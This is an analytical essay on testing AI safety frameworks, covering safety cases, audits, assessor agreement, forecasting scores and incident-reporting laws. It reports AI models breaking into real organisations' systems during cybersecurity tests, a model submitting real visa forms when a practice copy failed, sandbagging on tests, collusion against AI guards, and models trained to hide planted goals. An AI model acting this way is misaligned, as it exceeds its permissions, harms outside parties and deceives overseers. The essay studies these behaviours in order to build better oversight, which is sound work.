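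They next ask how good the system has to be. That is partly a political decision about who bears the risk and who gains. It also affects how engineers must work, because trying harder with methods that suit everyday products doesn't achieve extremely low failure rates. A critical system needs a different design, often with a simple "guard" that checks or limits what the complicated part can do. For example, a nuclear protection system can keep a reactor safe by monitoring a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, without a detailed model of the core.

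Bloomfield and Rushby complained that AI companies mostly rely on adjusting the model itself, which "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". Companies such as Anthropic now also run separate classifiers. But these are usually machine-learning models too, so engineers can't analyse them as fully as they could analyse a simple guard.

How far to trust a system depends partly on how well a test's results support the conclusion someone wants to draw from them. For ordinary software, engineers have a theory of testing that connects a measured claim, such as "We tested every branch of the code and found no errors", to a useful one, such as "The program contains no unreachable code". For an AI model, the measured claim might be that it gave wrong answers to 45 of 50 questions about making a pathogen, and the useful claim would be that it can't help a novice make one. Nobody has a well-tested theory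 that connects those two claims. The questions might have been the wrong ones, the testers might have asked them badly, or the model might have answered badly on purpose.

A careful argument can be persuasive and still be wrong. The arithmetic in Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS was correct, but the assessment assumed that pilots would react in four seconds, and they took much longer.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in writing these arguments. Their remedy is to attach explicit doubts, called defeaters, to any claim or piece of evidence. The developer must answer each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look the same if the opposite conclusion were true. If a model hiding an ability would give the same 45 wrong answers, those answers are no evidence that the model isn't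 hiding one.

These are sensible precautions, but they still depend on what people can think of. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept an argument only if nobody can conceive of new information that would overturn it. The engineers who designed the A320's braking logic presumably couldn't conceive of the landing at Warsaw. Experience with AI is also limited. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) found only a few attempts to apply safety cases to AI in high-hazard industries, and the examples it cites covered hypothetical systems and would be hard to extend.

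Safety cases have the advantage of making the argument explicit, so critics can see what to challenge. A reader of Boeing's argument could have asked where the four seconds came from, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review did after the crashes. There is much less to question in a checklist entry that reads "hazard assessment complete".

Some arguments are also much stronger than others. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This is more convincing than any calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. An AI developer might similarly argue that a model can't attack outside systems because its test environment has no internet connection. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, that argument would have rested on a false premise, because the connection was open. Even a good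 safety case therefore needs an auditor to check its premises.

### Refusing to go ahead

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five frameworks and found no company that had estimated the total risk it was creating or stated how much risk would be too much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay, but the three writers do not speak for the whole institute.

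Their argument doesn't depend on any particular disaster. A framework protects people from a dangerous ability only if the company thinks of that ability, its tests detect it, and its safeguards contain it. Collman and colleagues ask how likely each of these is to fail. Suppose each works 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27.1%.

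Even if each step worked 99% of the time, about 3% of dangerous abilities would get through. The frameworks don't estimate how often the steps work, and Collman and colleagues object that companies write as if these steps never failed. Google DeepMind, for instance, promised protections for models "reaching" a threshold, but it could promise them only for models it had assessed as reaching one. A test that finds no dangerous ability gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone else may find a better way to draw the ability out.

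They also doubt that a company can list the abilities that matter. A model might help someone engineer a pathogen because it knows a lot about biology, can learn almost any skill quickly, or is very good at planning and delegating. A company that tested only for knowledge of biology would miss the other two.

Other industries learn from their mistakes. Collman and colleagues point out that manufacturers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Society survived that delay because a car crash can kill only a limited number of people. Collman and colleagues see no such limit for advanced AI, and conclude that a company should estimate the total risk, then either stop or explain publicly why it is worth continuing.

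The essay covers old versions of the frameworks, including OpenAI's from 2023 and Anthropic's from March 2025. Both companies have since replaced those versions, and Anthropic's Risk Reports now discuss overall risk in much more detail. But the reports still rate risks as "low" or "very low", and nobody can add up those ratings or compare them with a limit.

If companies have to give numbers, those numbers may be no better founded than the failure rate of a SIL. Collman and colleagues accept that the first estimates would be guesses, but want companies to publish them anyway so that others can criticise them. That could help if nobody treats the guesses as measurements, though the history of SILs suggests that some people would.

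A more basic reply is that an imperfect framework may still be better than none. If a company is going to build a model anyway, tests that catch half of its dangerous abilities are worth having. Voluntary practice can also come before law. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* notes that INPO promoted professional safety norms before regulators made them compulsory, and that Volvo fitted three-point belts as standard nine years before American law required seat belts. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* recounts that companies from Amazon to G42 in the United Arab Emirates published frameworks in early 2025, around the time of an international summit. These frameworks differ, so lawmakers have several approaches to compare.

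Whether a framework is better than nothing depends on how people respond to it. Suppose it halves the chance of disaster from each risky model. If companies would have released the same models without it, everyone is safer. But if it reassures governments and customers enough that they accept three such models instead of one, the total risk rises by about half. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model after tests is an example of assessment making a company more cautious. The NRC's plan for fewer inspections shows how confidence in voluntary practice can lead to less protection elsewhere.

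Collman and colleagues are therefore right that a framework shouldn't count as permission to proceed. They don't ask companies to abandon their frameworks, and their point doesn't imply that companies should. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can make companies stop, and how likely disaster is if they don't. Better evidence about frameworks would settle only part of this disagreement.

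### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

All four positions involve comparing AI with industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The comparison is weaker in some respects than in others, and each weakness favours a different position.

DO-178 requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements, so someone has to be able to write those requirements down. Nobody can do that fully for a model that people will ask about almost anything. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. These problems count against importing standards like DO-178, but less against general ones like ISO 31000, which don't require a specification of the product. They also favour Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, because a company that uses a model for one purpose, such as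 adjusting a pump, can specify what the model must never do.

**Fast-changing models.** ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve, but an AI company may change a model or its filters several times in a month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls audits before release "a moving target". An annual audit would be out of date for much of the year, which favours the more ambitious kind of auditing, in which automatic monitoring detects changes and a finding lapses when its assumptions no longer hold. A safety case that took months to write would have the same problem, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby want software to help keep the arguments current.

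Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. This helps the voluntary schemes that Simpson and colleagues favour, because every company can join one group and each member knows that a disaster at one would hurt them all. But it also makes auditing harder. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, and Brundage and colleagues think such a limit may be impractical with so few clients. Researchers would also have very few companies to compare.

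Unlike a relay, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. It may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may act more recklessly because it treats the situation as unreal, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. This gives the most support to Collman and colleagues' position, because the other approaches all rely on tests. A borrowed standard would require them, auditors would repeat them, and a safety case would cite them as evidence.

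Auditors with access to a model's internal workings might detect some sandbagging, and Brundage and colleagues include this work at level 2. Guards are another partial solution because they limit what a model can do regardless of how it behaved in testing. But Collman and colleagues point out that if the guard is itself an AI model, the guarded model might outwit a weaker guard or collude with a copy of itself. Simple physical limits, such as having no network connection, avoid both problems, but many of the tasks people want these models to do require a connection.

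## How an AI safety framework could be tested before it is relied on

Researchers can test parts of a framework without waiting for a catastrophe by studying events that happen much more often. They have already audited models with deliberately planted flaws, and governments have begun to require incident reports. The other designs below are proposals. Two adapt ideas about software standards. Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether assessors read a requirement the same way, and McDermid suggested checking whether a standard's higher levels leave less doubt than its lower ones.

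### Writing a claim that could turn out to be false

A test needs a claim that some possible result would contradict. OpenAI's promise of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk can't be tested this way, because the company could repeat it after almost any result. Live monitoring of cybersecurity evaluations would be a better thing to test, since Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during such evaluations. The claim might be that stopping a run whenever a live monitor raises an alarm, rather than reviewing the records afterwards, will at least halve the share of runs in which a model breaks into a system it wasn't permitted to target.

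This claim specifies which failure should become rarer, by how much, and compared with what. The amount matters because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, people can't judge whether an improvement is worth its cost from a study that shows only which of two options works better.

Engineers could test whether live monitoring reduces harmful actions by running AI models on a sealed network of decoy companies and choosing at random which runs to monitor live. Random choice removes the selection effect found in studies of certified companies. When Anthropic recreated its incidents, two newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs. If live monitoring cut that to 15%, a study of 121 runs with it and 121 without would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas a similar study of aircraft losses would take centuries.

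A good result would apply only to that monitor, those models and those scenarios, so the company would have to repeat the test after any large change. The company may also prefer not to publish a claim it could fail to meet. Graydon and Holloway suggested that regulators who accept conformance to a standard could write their own definition of success, and regulators who rely on AI safety frameworks could do the same.

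### Whether assessors reach the same decision

A capability threshold is of little use if two competent people can look at the same results and disagree about whether the model has crossed it. To find out how often this happens, researchers could give two independent assessors the same set of case files, each containing a model's test results and a description of its safeguards. Each assessor would decide alone whether to pass each model or hold it back for stronger safeguards. There are too few frontier models for a large study, but researchers could make more files by altering the results of past evaluations.

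Suppose that two assessors each read 100 files and decide as follows:

| | Second assessor passes the model | Second assessor holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes the model | 70 | 10 |
| First assessor holds it back | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 files out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them passes 80% of the models, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. The chance that both pass a model is 0.8 × 0.8, and the chance that both hold it back is 0.2 × 0.2, which gives 68% agreement by luck. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

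κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than luck would produce. The bottom row of the table shows that the second assessor would release half of the 20 models that the first would hold back. A company that could choose its assessor would therefore have a good chance of getting the answer it wanted.

One hundred files also give only a rough estimate, with a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.13 to 0.62. Researchers would need more files, or more assessors, to tell poor agreement from fairly good agreement.

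If agreement is low, the assessors' written reasons should show why. Perhaps one thinks "significantly help" means saving a novice a week, and the other thinks it means making an impossible task possible. The company could then rewrite the threshold and repeat the test with new files, which would cost little compared with most safety research.

Some of the files should describe models whose dangerous abilities were discovered later, so that researchers know the correct answer. High agreement wouldn't show that the assessors were right, because they might share the same mistaken belief. Including these files would also help show whether assessors have the skills and education to judge the safety arguments they receive, a question Holloway and Johnson raised at the 2014 workshop.

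### Finding flaws that someone planted

Even good assessors depend on the tests that produced their evidence. Researchers can measure how much those tests miss by planting known flaws and counting how many the testers find. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Most of the teams found it.

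*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) took this much further with 56 language models, each with a hidden behaviour. The researchers planted these behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, in different ways and trained the models not to confess to them. They then built an AI agent to investigate the models and compared different sets of tools by how often the agent succeeded with them. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation.

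The success of the audits depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Models that had learned a behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and models that had been better trained not to confess were harder still. Nobody knows which of these planted flaws a naturally occurring one would resemble.

Suppose a company's auditors find 45 of 50 planted flaws. Their detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. Even if they found all 50, the lower limit would be about 93%. The company could use these figures in its risk report instead of guesses. If the initial chance of a serious hidden flaw were 10%, a clean audit would cut it to 2.4% at a 78% detection rate and to 0.3% at a 97% rate.

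But the calculation holds only for flaws like the planted ones. The auditors might have found 39 of 40 flaws that came from documents and only 6 of 10 that came from demonstrations. The overall rate would still be 90%, but it would overstate the chance of finding a flaw of the second kind. Researchers should report a separate rate for each kind of flaw and keep some kinds secret until the test. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, which helps other researchers but also lets a company tune its audit to those flaws.

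The auditors should also receive some models with no planted flaw. An auditor who called every model dangerous would catch all 50 flaws, but the company would soon ignore the warnings.

A framework includes people and procedures as well as models, so researchers could plant flaws there too. In a test environment, they could leave open a connection that leads only to a decoy network and see whether anyone notices before the evaluation begins. They could also send reviewers a correct alarm among many false ones, or switch off a filter on an internal copy of a model. Senior managers would need to approve the exercise, but the staff who run the checks shouldn't know when it will happen. These tests are realistic because Anthropic's break-ins began with an open connection, and its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

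### Whether stricter tiers leave less risk

Frameworks require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, on the assumption that the extra requirements achieve something. McDermid's question about software standards applies here, and AI researchers can often answer it by experiment. They could set up two versions of the same model, one with the lower tier's safeguards and one with the higher tier's, randomly assign outside attackers to one or the other, and give everyone the same number of hours. If the attackers extract as many dangerous answers from the higher-tier version as from the lower-tier one, the extra safeguards aren't adding protection against people like them.

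That experiment measures the safeguards but not the risk that remains, because the higher tier applies to more capable models. Suppose a model in the lower tier would contribute to 10 serious cases of misuse a year without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent half of them, leaving 5. A model in the higher tier might contribute to 200 cases without safeguards, so even if its safeguards prevent 90% of them, 20 remain. The higher tier's safeguards are much better, but the public faces four times as many cases. A company that claims its framework keeps risk steady as models improve would have to show that its safeguards strengthen at least as fast as the danger grows.

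Researchers could test audits in a similar way. If the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues work as intended, a team with level 2 access should find more planted flaws than an equally skilled team with level 1 access.

Some parts of a framework, such as rules about who approves a release, are hard to study by experiment, but McDermid's expert review can still be used to assess them.

### Scoring a company's predictions

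A company that understands its models should be able to predict much of what its tests and monitors will find. Before each evaluation, staff could write down the probability that the model will exceed a certain score, or that outside attackers will get past the filters within 20 hours. Every quarter they could also predict the number of near misses. They would give the predictions to an outsider before anyone knew the results, so that nobody could revise them afterwards.

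The Brier score is a simple way to grade such predictions. It is the average, across all events, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a company gives a 10% chance to each of 20 possible safeguard failures, and six of them happen. Its score is

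[6 × (0.1 − 1)² + 14 × (0.1 − 0)²] / 20 = 0.25.

The company has done no better than someone who answered 50% every time. If the 10% figures had been right and the failures independent, the chance of six or more failures would have been only about 1%. A regulator would have good reason to doubt the company's next statement that a risk is low.

A company could improve its score by choosing easy questions, so an outsider should set some of them. It would also help to put the same questions to forecasters who have seen only public information. If they do as well as the company, its private tests aren't helping it much to predict those events. The people making the predictions shouldn't run the evaluations, because they could make a prediction come true by testing less thoroughly.

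A company that predicts common events well may still be unable to predict disasters, just as a chemical plant's injury rate is a poor guide to its risk of an explosion. Poor predictions are more informative, because a company that is often surprised by its own filters and monitors gives others little reason to trust its estimate of an event that has never happened.

### Comparing incidents over time

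Tests before release can't fully reproduce real use, so researchers also need to know whether incidents become less frequent after a company adopts a safeguard. Near misses are the best events to count because they are more common than serious harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Between May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised.

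Researchers have to count exposure as well as incidents. Suppose a company records 12 near misses in two million hours of work by its AI agents, and 20 in ten million hours the next year. The count rises by two-thirds, but the rate falls from six per million hours to two. The lower rate suggests progress, unless the company has become worse at noticing near misses or started giving the agents safer tasks.

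The number of incidents a company finds depends heavily on how hard it looks. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. One remedy is for the company to keep records of what its agents did and run the same detection program over both years' records. Both counts would then be made in the same way, even if the company's monitoring had improved in between.

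New state laws start at different times, but they would be hard to use as a natural experiment. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's begin in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Researchers could use difference-in-differences, as in the studies of workplace certification, if some developers came under a law before others. But the largest AI developers operate in all three states and mostly have one framework for all of them, so a company that New York's law will cover in 2027 has usually been under California's since 2026. A reporting law also raises the number of recorded incidents, which can make safety appear to get worse just as the law begins.

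There are also very few companies to compare. Suppose three of six developers adopt a safeguard early, and afterwards all three improve more than any of the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even this clear result would have a one-in-20 chance of happening by luck. A developer may also release several models in a year, each with new abilities and new users, so the model in use after a safeguard is adopted is rarely the same as the one before.

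Comparisons inside a company are more promising. A developer introducing a new monitor could give it to a randomly chosen half of its teams this month and to the other half three months later. All the teams would use the same models and work under the same managers. The calculation for aircraft fleets suggests that about 69 independent near misses would be enough to detect a halving in their rate. A large developer might well have that many, but one badly configured environment can cause dozens at once, and those would not be independent.

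### What companies have to report in late 2026

Several governments now require developers to report incidents, but mostly serious ones. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. New York will allow 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice have between two and 15 days, depending on severity, and must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* puts the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach at five days.

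| Place | Time allowed for a first report | When the rules apply | What happens to the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | Since January 2026 | Confidential; the state publishes anonymised totals yearly from January 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | Exempt from the public records law |
| European Union | 2 to 15 days | AI Office enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Go to the AI Office |

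The date for the European Union comes from Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In July, the governor of Illinois signed a law that goes beyond reporting and requires yearly audits of the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026).

These laws will produce few reports of near misses. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but it counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The visa applications would probably not have qualified. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*,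 reported that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify either. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, finds that the same break-in was reportable in Europe, but warns that future incidents may not be.

Governments are trying to learn more. In November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same month, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing during training, development and use. A White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but Hoefer notes that the detailed federal guidance on handling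 them is voluntary. A bill with reporting and audit requirements had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The data that researchers would need

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. To serve that purpose well, incident reports would have to be part of a larger set of data:

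- **Definitions.** Companies need to mean the same thing by "near miss" or "loss of control", or their counts can't be compared. The European Commission (2025) has said that it wants its incident rules to match a common reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wherever possible.
- **Exposure.** Researchers need the number of runs, hours or users behind each count, and what the models had permission to do.
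- **Near misses.** These should include cases that the company considered harmless, because an outsider may judge them differently.
- **Failed checks.** An alarm that a reviewer dismissed, an evaluation that nobody ran and an audit that missed a flaw all help to show which part of the framework failed.

California's yearly totals won't be enough to test a framework, because the state will remove the details that connect an incident to a company's safeguards. But companies have good reasons not to publish those details. With so few developers, removing a company's name may not hide its identity, and a full description of a break-in could help the next attacker.

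A regulator could hold the data, because it can compel companies to hand them over. But it can also fine companies, which may discourage them from looking hard for their own mistakes. The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle has yet to be proven in practice.

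An independent body might get fuller reports. Graydon and Holloway suggested a trusted broker for software records, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. That non-profit could also act as the broker. Researchers would analyse the records on its computers and publish only results that didn't reveal secrets. The non-profit would need the power to check that companies had sent everything, because otherwise those that reported most carefully would look worse than those that left things out.

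### How much reliance each result would justify

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that how critical a decision is matters as well as how critical the system is. Their point applies to AI releases. A company that gives a model to 100 vetted testers can withdraw it the next day, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, nobody can recall them. Publishing the weights needs much better evidence, even though the model and the framework are the same.

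A reasonable rule would be to rely on a framework only for the kinds of failure its tests covered, and only until the model or its safeguards change significantly. Under this rule, decisions that are harder to reverse would also rely less on the framework. The table shows one way to apply the rule. Each row assumes the framework has also passed the tests in the rows above.

| Tests passed | Reliance that the evidence could support |
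|---|---|
| None | Use the framework to question the company and hold it to its promises, but don't relax any other protection |
| Assessors agree, and are right on files with known answers | Use its thresholds to trigger safeguards and to enforce the company's commitments |
| Auditors find most planted flaws, with few false alarms | Let a clean audit lower the estimated risk from flaws of the same kinds, and support small releases that the company can reverse |
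| Stricter tiers leave no more risk, and the company predicts results well | Support wider releases in stages, with limits on what the model can reach |
| Incident rates fall compared with similar work without the safeguard | Treat conformance as evidence of fewer incidents of the kinds counted, and consider reducing protections that duplicate it |

A failure on one test should count even if the framework later passes a harder one. For example, a falling incident rate may show that one safeguard works, but nobody can depend on a threshold to trigger that safeguard if assessors can't agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

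None of these results would justify relying on a framework alone to release a model that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because the tests use only flaws that people thought to plant and incidents that people survived. A regulator would also want protection that still works if the framework misses something, such as keeping the model away from the systems it would need to cause the harm.
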